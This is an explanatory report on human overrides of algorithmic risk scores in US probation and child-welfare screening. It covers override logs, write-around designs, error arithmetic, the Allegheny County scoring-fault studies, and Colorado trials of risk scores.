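# Human override of algorithmic decisions: write-over and write-around designs, and what override records reveal

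## What an override is and how it gets recorded

A human override occurs when a person with authority over a case departs from a computer system's recommendation. Courts, probation services, child-welfare hotlines, hospitals and benefit offices use systems that turn recorded facts about a person into a score or a proposed action. Many of these systems are fairly simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, finds that most tools in use there appear to rest on classical statistics and that machine learning is rare.

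Staff usually have the final say, and the EU's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems. Supporters argue that no formula can capture everything an officer or a doctor learns about a person. However, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, cite more than 60 years of research in which statistical tools predicted better than unstructured professional judgment. Overriding a tool may therefore make the decision worse.

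A system's score, or prediction, is an estimate, such as the chance that police will arrest a person again within a year. Its recommendation is the action it proposes based on that estimate, such as to release, detain, investigate, or visit twice a month. An override is a decision by an authorised person that differs from the recommendation. A judge who thinks a score is far too high but follows the recommendation has not made an override. The override log is the stored record of recommendations, final decisions, who made them and when, and any reasons given. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations on which a person made a decision.

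### One case, from interview to database

US federal probation officers supervise people who are serving probation or a term in the community after prison. They use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to decide how closely to supervise each person. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016) describe the procedure used at the time in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*. All three worked for the courts' administrative office, which built the PCRA.

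In a hypothetical case, an officer scores a man newly released from prison on 15 items that cover criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks and attitude to supervision. His points add up to 9 on a scale from 0 to 18. Fixed cut-offs turn the total into a level, which is low for up to 5 points, low/moderate for 6 to 9, moderate for 10 to 12 and high for 13 or more. The man's level is therefore low/moderate, and this is in effect the recommendation, because the level sets the intensity of supervision. Officers made an average of 1.7 contacts a month for each person left at low/moderate, compared with 3.3 for each person at high. These contacts were either with the person or with others who knew them, such as employers and relatives.

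If the officer thinks the score understates the danger, she can ask for a higher level. She can request a "policy" override if the man belongs to a listed group: sex offenders, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with severe mental illness, and young offenders with long records. For any other reason, she needs a "discretionary" override and must write a full justification. A supervising officer must approve either kind. The database then records the original level, the new one and the reason.

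The official override is only one of several places where a person can leave the path.

| Stage | What happens | How a person can depart | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The officer scores 15 items | Score an item higher or lower than the facts warrant | A different score and no override |
| Score and recommendation | The total falls into one of four levels | No official route: the cut-offs are fixed | None |
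| Decision | The officer accepts the level or asks for another | Override | Both levels and a reason |
| Approval | A supervisor reviews the request | Refuse it | Visible only if the system keeps refused requests |
| Practice | The officer supervises the man | See him more or less often than his level implies | Apparent agreement, unless someone checks the contact records |

The way officers record their reasons affects how many overrides are counted as discretionary. A reason code is a fixed option, chosen from a list, that records why a person overrode. The boxes for policy overrides are reason codes. For discretionary overrides, officers wrote free text, often at length, and Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten had to use text-mining software to sort it. They classified 90 percent of 3,121 discretionary overrides. In 45 percent of the 3,121, the officer had written down a policy reason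 that already had a box, such as a sex offence or serious mental illness. Reclassifying those cases as policy overrides lowered discretionary overrides from about 5.3 percent of the 58,524 assessments to 2.9 percent and left the total override rate at 9.4 percent.

After the recoding, two-thirds of the overrides in that total were policy overrides, and nearly three-quarters of those concerned sex offenders. Under judicial policy, officers were to place sex offenders at the highest level at first while they looked into the case. Much of the log therefore reflects a standing rule that conflicted with the formula, and only a minority of entries reflect an officer's own view of one person.

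### Write-over and write-around designs

In a write-over design, the person replaces the system's output inside the system, so the log can hold both the output and the replacement. For example, if a home thermostat is scheduled for 18 degrees and someone turns the dial to 21, the device can store both figures. In a write-around design, people cannot replace the output, or can do so only with great difficulty, so those who disagree change the inputs, use another pathway or act outside the system. In an office where the building manager has locked the thermostat, a cold employee may lay an ice pack on the sensor. The heating then comes on, and the stored data show a cold room and a normal response to it.

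Both names are descriptive labels with no settled usage in the research literature. The nearest established term is "workaround". *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms* (2025) traces many workarounds to forms that don't fit the facts people have to enter, and notes that users are often unaware of the consequences. Researchers find workarounds through interviews, or by comparing the intended process with what users did.

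A write-around may appear in the log as agreement. The man in the invented example scores 9 points, one short of moderate. An officer who wants him rated moderate, but would rather not write a justification or involve her supervisor, can add one point to one item. The database would then show a score of 10, a recommendation of moderate and a decision of moderate. The case would not be counted as an override, and anyone who later tested the tool's accuracy would be using a score the officer chose to get the rating she wanted.

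People can also produce such a record without lying outright. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping around algorithmic systems, lists milder possibilities alongside falsification: people may time an entry to their advantage, interpret events sympathetically, leave something out, or avoid activities that the system records. A low override rate could therefore mean that staff find the recommendations sound or that they have stopped using the override function.

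Which of the two designs a system has depends on how difficult or risky it is to override, as well as on whether it has an override button. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy authority, describes interfaces whose controls are too unclear or too slow to use, and operators who hold back for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right. It also suggests that operators might have to explain why they reject an output. Such explanations make a log more useful, but they also make disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing. The extra work can apply in only one direction. At the child-welfare hotline studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close certain high-scoring calls without an investigation,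 but not to refer them for investigation.

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues argue against banning overrides, even though their own results might seem to favour a ban. They warn that officers without an override could manipulate the scores or supervise low-risk people more intensively than their risk level warrants. This warning is a prediction based on earlier writing on juvenile justice, because federal officers had always had the override.

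### Broken legs, noise and two kinds of bias

The classic argument for letting people depart from a formula comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who did much to establish that formulas usually predict better than clinicians. He imagined a man who goes to the cinema on the same evening almost every week. A formula based on his habits gives a high probability that he will go tonight. An observer who learns that the man has just broken his leg should obviously set the formula aside. Later writers use "broken leg" to mean a rare fact that the formula does not contain and that decides the case at hand. The formula omits the broken leg because too few people in the data had one for anyone to estimate its effect.

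Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the same idea in symbols. A tool predicts from recorded characteristics X, such as age and prior offences, so its prediction is f(X). A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for facts missing from the data, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε stands for noise, such as fatigue or a striking but uninformative impression of the defendant. Broken legs belong to U. A judge cannot be sure by introspection whether a strong impression is U or ε. The judge may also weight X differently from the formula, which adds no new facts.

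Federal officers seem to have often reweighted factors that the PCRA already scores. In the larger dataset of Cohen and colleagues' 2020 study (259,571 people), over half of the reasons for discretionary overrides concerned such factors, including substance abuse, criminal history and employment. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting. Other reasons, such as electronic location monitoring or the collection of fines, concerned the officer's workload and had little to do with risk. The reasons in the first group may not all be reweighting, because a broad heading can hide a "broken leg", an important fact that the tool misses. For example, an item on drug problems may not distinguish a lapse some years ago from an overdose last week.

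People can also go wrong by barely weighing the facts of the case. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's output even when the system performs better than the person. Experiments have found it especially after people see the system make a mistake.

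De-Arteaga and colleagues note that automation bias and algorithm aversion come largely from different kinds of task. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where an attentive person could find the right answer. Algorithm aversion appears mainly in forecasts of behaviour, where people and algorithms are both often wrong and users see the errors. Users of risk scores can show both tendencies, rejecting sound advice and accepting bad advice in the same week, even though most risk scores are forecasts. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, where intervention could have helped most.

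### A thousand recommendations

An override is corrective if the recommendation was wrong and harmful if the recommendation was right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes/no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Staff override 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones.

| Recommendation | Followed | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
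| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong. Staff override 60 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the sound ones, for an overall override rate of 15 percent. This corrects 60 errors but adds 90, so the total rises from 100 to 130. Staff add more errors than they correct because there are nine times as many sound recommendations as wrong ones.

The general rule takes two lines. If W recommendations are wrong, and staff make C corrective and H harmful overrides, then

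final errors = W − C + H.

This is smaller than W only if C is greater than H. So if all errors are equally serious, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides replace wrong recommendations. In the example, 60 of the 150 overrides did, or 40 percent.

W drops out of that condition, but the tool's error rate still matters, which is clear when the condition is written in rates. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, s the share of wrong ones that staff override, and r the share of right ones that they override. C exceeds H only if s/r is greater than (1 − e)/e. With e at 10 percent, staff must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one; in the example they are six times as likely. The same staff would reduce errors if the tool were worse. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, they would correct 120 and spoil 80,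 and errors would fall from 200 to 160. If only 50 were wrong, they would correct 30 and spoil 95, and errors would rise to 115. An office that buys a more accurate system but keeps overriding at the same rates may therefore find that its overrides add errors instead of removing them.

Errors are seldom equally harmful. If each corrective override prevents a harm of size b and each harmful one causes a harm of size h, overrides break even when the share that are corrective is h/(b + h). If a missed danger is four times as bad as a needless precaution, overrides that add precaution do more good than harm once more than a fifth of them are corrective. The staff in the example easily exceed that share.

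The table also simplifies real recommendations. Many systems offer more than two options, so an override can replace one wrong level with another. And because a risk level is a probability, one person's later arrest can't show whether it was right, so analysts compare groups. Cohen and colleagues (2016) studied 1,272 people whom the PCRA had rated low risk and officers had moved to high. Within a year, police had arrested 4.2 percent of them, compared with 4.0 percent of the low-risk people whom officers left alone and 32 percent of the people whom the PCRA itself rated high. Those overrides do not appear to have picked out more dangerous people.

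The 2020 study measured the loss with the AUC, the probability that someone who is later arrested has a higher risk level than someone who is not, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Among the 27,480 people with overrides, the AUC fell from 0.67 with the original levels to 0.56 with the adjusted ones. Most of the drop came from the sex-offender policy, which put nearly everyone it applied to at a single level and lowered the AUC for that group to 0.51. The drop for discretionary overrides was smaller, from 0.67 to 0.63.

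### Outcomes that nobody can observe

These arrest figures don't rule out that some people were as dangerous as their officers thought, because extra attention may have kept them out of trouble. Low-risk people whom officers moved to high had 3.1 contacts a month, compared with 1.1 for those left at low, and people with overrides were also far more likely to receive treatment. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate is 15.0 percent under both the original and the adjusted levels. But the two rates have to match, because both classifications sort the same people after the same supervision, so the match isn't evidence against an effect of the extra attention.

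Everyone under federal supervision remains in the community, where they can be arrested. In other settings, some decisions make the outcome impossible to observe. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, the defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether he would have missed one if released. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decision itself determines whether the outcome is observed.

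Suppose that in the thousand cases the system always recommends release, that this is wrong if the defendant would miss court, and that every override is a detention. The court sees 850 releases, 810 appearances and 40 missed dates, but it cannot see whether the 150 people in jail would have appeared. If 60 of them would have missed court, as in the table, the judges prevented 60 errors but made 90, so their overrides made things worse. The court's records would be identical if all 150 would have missed court, in which case the judges prevented 150 errors, or if none would have, in which case they made 150. Economists have developed methods for estimating the missing outcomes, but all of them need assumptions that cannot be drawn from the log alone. Overrides toward leniency are easier to check because when a judge releases someone whom the system recommended detaining, the court can see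 whether the defendant appears.

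## Allegheny County: hotline staff facing miscalculated child-risk scores

Missing outcomes make it hard to tell whether an override was right. A database fault at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline helped researchers partly overcome this problem. For many months, the fault caused the hotline's system to show staff wrong risk scores. Researchers later obtained corrected scores and could compare them with the scores staff saw and the decisions staff made.

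The hotline serves Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at the hotline in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) calls it the first automated predictive model to aid child-protection decisions. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as defined by statute. The tool matters for the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect and which staff may investigate or close.

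### The score and the default

A call screener takes down the report, looks through the family's county records and runs the tool, which displays a number from 1 to 20. A supervisor then reviews the file and makes the final decision. Accounts differ on one detail. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), who observed and interviewed 13 staff for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, write that screeners settled on a recommendation before running the tool. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, place the recommendation after the score. (The two Chengs are different people.)

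The first version of the tool contained two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if staff closed the call. The other estimated the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if staff investigated. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering 5% of cases. Staff saw the highest score from either model for any child on the call. For example, if one child scored 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and a sibling scored 10 and 3, staff saw 15.

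Staff saw scores of 15 and above labelled as high risk, and Cheng and colleagues treat that label as a recommendation to investigate. If any child's removal score reached 18, the system made a firmer recommendation by flagging the call as a "mandatory screen-in", which made investigation the default. A supervisor could still close the call after documenting the reasons.

This is a write-over design. Supervisors already made the final decision on every call, so the flag mainly added a default and some paperwork. They still closed many flagged calls. Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors closed the calls of 21 percent of children with removal scores in the mandatory range. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they closed 34 percent of calls that displayed the flag, and Cheng and Chouldechova's data imply 37 percent. The studies counted different sets of calls, and Cheng and colleagues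 used corrected scores, so some of the flags they counted never appeared on a screen.

### The fault

The tool drew its inputs from county databases during the call. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier reports could be scored as if it had none. Staff did not know about this fault, but they could still see the correct records. Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to February 2019, although Cheng and colleagues treat scores after December 2017 as correct. A smaller source of error was harder to avoid. As a case develops, staff may learn that a different adult was the alleged perpetrator, which changes the inputs when analysts rerun the model.

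This produced a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control expose cases to different conditions. No researcher could ethically have shown hotline staff false scores on purpose. If staff relied only on the displayed score, they would investigate calls with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether that score was right or wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues published their first analysis in 2020 and a larger one in 2022. In the 2022 follow-up, which covers 10,946 calls between August 2016 and December 2017, the displayed score was too low in 53 percent of calls, too high in 24 percent and correct in 22 percent. Most errors were small, but a small error could push a removal score across the threshold of 18. Adding up the counts in De-Arteaga and colleagues' appendix gives this picture:

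| Corrected removal score | Flag displayed | No flag displayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or more | 891 | 1,958 | 2,849 |
| Below 18 | 41 | 8,056 | 8,097 |
| Total | 932 | 10,014 | 10,946 |

More than two-thirds of the calls that should have carried a flag appeared without one. Only 41 calls carried a flag by mistake.

The comparison has two limits. The corrected score is what the tool would have estimated with the right inputs, and it can still be wrong about a particular child. The errors were also not random. De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict their size from other facts about the case, so families with wrong scores may have differed from families with correct ones.

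### What staff did with wrong scores

Staff responded to the tool by changing which families they investigated. In the 2020 analysis of 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent among calls with a corrected removal score of 18 or more, while investigations of low- and moderate-risk calls fell. Staff investigated about 45 percent of all calls both before and after launch, probably because the agency investigates as many families as its resources allow.

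The 2022 follow-up used more calls and adjusted for the month, the individual screener and the type of allegation. It found that the shift was concentrated among calls that should have carried the flag. Among other calls, a higher score was on average no more strongly tied to investigation than before launch. The concentration is puzzling because most of the calls that should have carried the flag did not display it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that these calls usually still displayed fairly high scores, and that the launch may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

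Scores that were too low provide the clearest evidence that staff did not follow the display blindly. Among calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score understated the risk and around 30 percent of the rest. The results of the investigations seemed to support these decisions, since the agency accepted for services more than half of the investigated families with understated scores, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range. Staff investigated calls that should have carried a flag at about the same rate whatever score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

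Some of that difference probably comes from the families rather than from staff correcting the score. If staff had corrected for the fault perfectly, they would have treated two calls with the same corrected score alike, whatever the screen displayed. In the 2022 follow-up, the odds of an investigation were about 70 percent higher for calls with an understated score than for correctly scored calls at the same corrected score. Those investigations also led to services more often. These families were apparently at higher risk than even the corrected score indicated, perhaps because the caller described something that the databases did not contain. The finding is still evidence against automation bias, but the gap between 60 and 30 percent overstates how much error staff removed.

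It also does not show that anyone recognised a score as wrong. A screener who recommended an investigation because the file listed four earlier reports would have "corrected" a low score without giving the score much thought.

Staff were much less successful with scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova compared calls with the same displayed score and similar recorded characteristics. Understated scores raised the chance of an investigation by about 12 percentage points relative to correct scores, whereas overstated scores lowered it by less than 4. Among calls without a flag, overstated scores made no statistically detectable difference. Staff may have resisted low scores more readily than high ones because they worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly. Cheng and Chouldechova also suggest overstatements are harder to spot.

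The mandatory flag is the most direct test of overrides because it comes with a definite recommendation. In the 2020 analysis, staff investigated 66 percent of all calls that displayed the flag and 57 percent of those that displayed it in error. De-Arteaga and colleagues took this as a sign that staff could tell when the flag was wrong. But the larger follow-up contained only 41 wrongly flagged calls, so a few different decisions would change the rate noticeably. In the follow-up, wrongly flagged calls that staff investigated seemed less likely than comparable calls to lead to services or a reopened case. This hints that the flag caused some needless investigations, but the estimate did not meet the paper's threshold for statistical significance.

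Even if the 57 percent is accurate, it is weak evidence that overriding flags reduced errors. Staff closed about 43 percent of wrongly flagged calls and 34 percent of correctly flagged ones, so they were about 1.3 times as likely to override a wrong flag as a correct one. With the 2022 counts of 891 correct flags and 41 wrong ones, they would have needed to be about 22 times as likely for corrective overrides to outnumber harmful ones. At the 2020 rates, staff would have overridden roughly 18 wrong flags and 300 correct ones.

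That calculation treats a correct flag as a correct recommendation, which overrates the tool. A supervisor may close a high-scoring call because the allegation is trivial or because an investigator visited the family last week. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the county never expected staff to follow every score, since predicted risk is only one reason to investigate. We can therefore learn from the fault how staff handled errors in the score, but much less about whether their other 300 or so overrides were sensible.

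### Experience before the tool

Many screeners had learned the job before the county introduced the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this on 28,736 calls from December 2016 to December 2019. They divided 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 seniors had handled at least 300 calls both before and after the score's launch, the 16 juniors had started after the launch and handled at least 300, and the other 49 were mostly temporary staff.

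At the average displayed score of about 13, juniors' calls were about 6 percentage points less likely to lead to an investigation than seniors' calls with similar recorded characteristics. Juniors' decisions also tracked the score somewhat more closely. Each extra point was associated with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in the chance of an investigation for juniors, compared with 0.8 for seniors.

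Even so, Cheng and Chouldechova found no sign that juniors were worse at compensating for the miscalculated scores. On calls without a flag, an understated score raised the chance of an investigation by about 14 percentage points for seniors and temporary staff and 15 for juniors. On flagged calls, supervisors seemed somewhat more willing to close an overstated case from a senior screener, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

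This weakens the idea that only people trained without the tool can catch its mistakes. Experience may still matter, because the juniors worked alongside experienced colleagues and a supervisor reviewed their decisions. The study did not test an office where nobody had ever made these decisions without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova measured only how decisions varied with the score, and make no claim about which group decided better.

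### The dispute over race

Over half of the reports to Allegheny County's child-protection system involve a Black child, although 13.5 percent of residents are Black. Investigations can distress families and lead to a child's removal, so researchers have asked whether the tool widens the gap. Their answers appear to conflict, mainly because the studies compare the staff's decisions with different alternatives.

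Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of automatically investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. They first calculated that this policy would have led to investigations of 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, whereas staff using the tool investigated 62 and 53 percent. The county then told the researchers about errors in the variables that identified children and active cases, and sent new data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all the analyses in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper. The revised figures for Black and white children were 68 and 50 percent under the hypothetical policy, a gap of about 18 points, and 50 and 43 percent under the staff's decisions, a gap of about 7.

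The new data also reversed the comparison between the tool's accuracy and the staff's. In the first analysis, decisions by the tool alone were more accurate than the staff's (51.0 versus 46.5 percent). In the second, they were slightly less accurate (48.4 versus 50.4 percent). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

The revised comparison on race also has a weakness. Cheng and colleagues chose the cut-off of 15 partly because it gave an overall investigation rate close to the real one, but with the corrected data the policy would have covered about 59 percent of Black and white children combined, while staff investigated 47 percent. This higher rate could explain some of the difference in the racial gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2022 follow-up by holding the overall rate fixed. They estimate that following the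 scores alone would have meant investigating 66 percent of calls involving a Black child and 51 percent of other calls, compared with 62 and 53 percent under staff. The gap is still wider under the scores alone, at 15 points against 9, so the finding that staff narrowed the tool's disparity seems fairly solid.

How workers narrowed the racial disparity is less certain. In a GroupLens article with the same title as the original paper, one of the paper's authors writes that most workers thought the tool scored families too high if they had long histories with public agencies, which Black families more often have. A few workers said they consciously tried to reduce disparities. Most saw the reduction as a side effect of reading the history in context, for instance by giving little weight to an old prison sentence. De-Arteaga and colleagues' regressions fit this account. Staff responded to changes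 in the score similarly for both racial groups, so the difference between their decisions and the tool's scores came from other facts they considered.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that comparing staff with the tool alone is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide without people. They compared decisions before and after the launch, using calls from 2010 to 2020. Before the launch, calls involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than calls involving white children. Introducing the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, and reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent. They got similar results for removals when they used a control group of reports that staff were legally required to investigate, since the tool could not affect the decision to investigate those reports.

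The two findings are compatible because a tool with a wide racial gap in its own scores can still narrow the gap in human decisions. Suppose the tool would give high scores to 60 of 100 Black families and 40 of 100 white families. Before the tool, staff investigate 70 percent of high-scoring Black families and 40 percent of low-scoring ones, compared with 60 and 30 percent for white families. With the tool, they investigate 70 percent of high-scoring families and 30 percent of low-scoring ones, whatever their race. The gap in investigation rates falls from 16 percentage points to 8.

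| Decision-maker | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (all high scores) | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Staff before the tool | 58 | 42 | 16 |
| Staff with the tool | 54 | 46 | 8 |

Each row totals 100 investigations. The tool makes staff treat families with the same score more alike, which removes one source of the gap. Staff also don't follow the score completely, so they don't reproduce the whole difference in scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues report something similar in the real data. Before the launch, calls involving Black children were 6 points more likely to lead to an investigation than calls involving white children with the same score. The later narrowing was concentrated at high scores, where the default to investigate applies.

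Researchers still disagree about whether the gap changed after the launch. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data it fell from 7.8 to 7.1 points, and in De-Arteaga and colleagues' follow-up it stayed at about 9. Both studies covered shorter periods than Rittenhouse and colleagues did, and De-Arteaga and colleagues' estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change of 3 points. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the 2026 study's three authors, belonged to the team that developed the tool, which is a reason to want an independent replication but not to dismiss the result.

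The gap may also shrink because the agency investigates more white families, rather than fewer Black ones. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, a campaigning group, made this objection to an earlier county-commissioned evaluation, in which disparities had fallen partly because the agency opened more cases on white children (NCCPR, 2019). Rittenhouse and colleagues answer that both needless investigations and missed dangers fell for both groups. But they identify these errors from later removals, which usually follow an investigation, so their measure depends in part on the decisions it is used to evaluate.

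The scoring fault makes the records on race harder to interpret. Scores were more often too low for Black families and more often too high for white families. During those months, staff investigated Black families about 3.5 percentage points more often than white families with the same displayed score, which might have looked like biased overriding. The difference almost disappeared when Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the direction of the scoring error. After the repair, the gap at the same score was 5.5 percentage points, but it also became negligible when they adjusted for the recorded characteristics of the call. They caution that those characteristics may themselves reflect past discrimination.

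### Whether the result would hold elsewhere

Staff in Allegheny County were well placed to resist wrong scores because they had spoken to the caller and could see the correct records behind the faulty inputs. A call took 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the report for the supervisor. Staff who see only the score, or the same faulty inputs as the model, would have much less information for correcting it. So would staff whose model weighs its inputs wrongly, since a correct case file would not reveal that fault.

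The display may have helped because it showed only a number, with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, since staff could have spotted a zero that should have been a four. It might also have led staff to trust the summary and stop opening the records. Their data cannot show which effect would have been stronger, because every screener used the same display.

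People may also differ in whether they catch scores that are too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but tended to discount it when it was mistakenly high. Hotline staff did roughly the reverse, resisting scores that were too low and having more trouble with those that were too high. Different users seem to resist different errors, so evidence that they catch one kind is weak evidence that they catch the other. Racial effects may also differ between agencies. In a trial at another agency, *Better Together?* (2025) found that access to a score narrowed the racial gap among low-risk children, whereas in Allegheny County the change came mainly at the top of the scale.

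Correcting individual cases also didn't show staff that the scores were systematically wrong, even though they investigated, apparently for good reasons, hundreds of families whose scores were too low. If Cheng and Chouldechova's date for the repair is right, the fault lasted two and a half years.

Allegheny County still uses the tool. According to its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the score predicts how likely a child is to come to harm over the next two years. Hotline workers weigh that prediction against what they know of the case, then choose a formal investigation, services or some less intrusive support. In November 2018, after the fault had first appeared, the county moved to a second version of the model, which dropped data on public assistance and added birth records. The studies of how staff handled wrong scores use calls from before August 2018, all scored by the first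 version.

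## Child-protection trials: what teams did with and without a risk score

The fault in Allegheny County let researchers compare accurate scores with inaccurate ones, but staff there had a score, accurate or not, on nearly every call. Two Colorado counties have run randomised trials in which teams saw a score for some families and not for others. One of them, Douglas County, also filmed its caseworkers' meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses what the caseworkers said.

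### The Douglas County meetings

In Douglas County, a small team of caseworkers decides whether the agency should investigate a report of abuse or neglect. They look up the family's history with child protection and the criminal courts, read the new report and discuss it until they agree. During the trial, the county randomly gave some teams access to a scoring tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide. These teams were to form a first view before opening the tool, then take the score into account.

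The tool uses 460 predictors from child-welfare and public-benefit records to estimate the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years. It displays a score from 1 to 20 and a chart of the removal rate at each score. At the time, the rate was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. The score does not take the new report into account. Because the tool does not recommend an action, a team that closed a case with a score of 19 was departing from a prediction but not strictly overriding a recommendation.

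The county filmed 52 meetings soon after introducing the tool. Research assistants transcribed the 41 usable recordings, which cover 207 reports, some handled without the score. Eiermann and colleagues grouped the caseworkers' remarks into themes they drew from the transcripts rather than from a preset list. They coded the remarks twice, independently, and used written memos to resolve disagreements.

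Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but mostly disregarded those in the middle. "That's a very neutral number for me," one caseworker said of a 12. The team had to choose between investigating and closing the case, and a 12 didn't clearly support either. Teams could have used the chart to agree on what removal rate justified an investigation, but they discussed only the score.

It is partly reasonable for teams to ignore scores in the middle of the scale, because removal rates there differ only moderately. But a team can also learn more from a score it didn't expect, so a 15 should matter more to someone who expected an 8 than to someone who expected a 15. One caseworker guessed that a family would score 8, learned that the score was 15, and said they would "stick with 8".

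When an extreme score matched the team's view, caseworkers took it as confirmation. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that agreed with their own view. This is a weakness, because scores that agree with the team can have the same faults as scores that don't. Caseworkers explained one surprisingly low score by saying that the family probably had no history with the agency. A low score that supported closing a case could have the same explanation, and would then offer little reassurance.

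### How caseworkers explained disagreement

When a score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually looked for a flaw in the tool instead of reconsidering their decision. They said the tool gave too much weight to old records and particular risk factors and missed the details of the case. One team closed a case with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. In four other cases, caseworkers defended closing the report by saying that the family was already in contact with social workers or that a parent had been referred to a substance-abuse counsellor.

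Such facts can be good reasons to depart from a score, since the tool either lacked them or could not account for their bearing on the new allegation. Other explanations were mistaken about how the tool worked. Caseworkers often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials. A reason based on such a mistake is a poor guide to what needs fixing in the tool, though the decision itself may still be right.

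Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases where a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker argued that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation.

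The researchers also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no significant association (p = 0.72). With so few reports, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Within the margin of error, a ten-point rise in the score could cut the odds of an investigation by more than half or raise them by almost 80 percent.

The full trial also found modest effects. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones. *Better Together?*, which describes an earlier report of the trial, reports slightly shorter discussions and too little statistical power to detect effects on children. The pandemic had disrupted the trial. Its design also blurred the comparison, because the county assigned access to the score by team and day, and a family reported twice might have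 a score the first time and none the second.

### Fewer injuries, but no shift toward high scores

*Better Together?*, by economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a trial in another large Colorado county that avoided that problem. They randomised households and kept each in the same group if someone reported it again. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five opened a similar tool for every family, but it displayed a score only for families in the intervention group. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

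Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records across the state. In the control group, children had an average of 0.166 injury-related admissions after the first 30 days. Access to the score reduced this average by 0.034, or 21 percent (p = 0.068). It also reduced an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

These results are encouraging but imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent. The researchers specified the six components of the index in advance, but not how they would combine them. They found no significant change in repeat reports or removals from home, although the trial was too small to detect even large changes in removals. The January 2025 version of *Better Together?* put the fall in injuries at 29 percent, which is larger than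 the current estimate.

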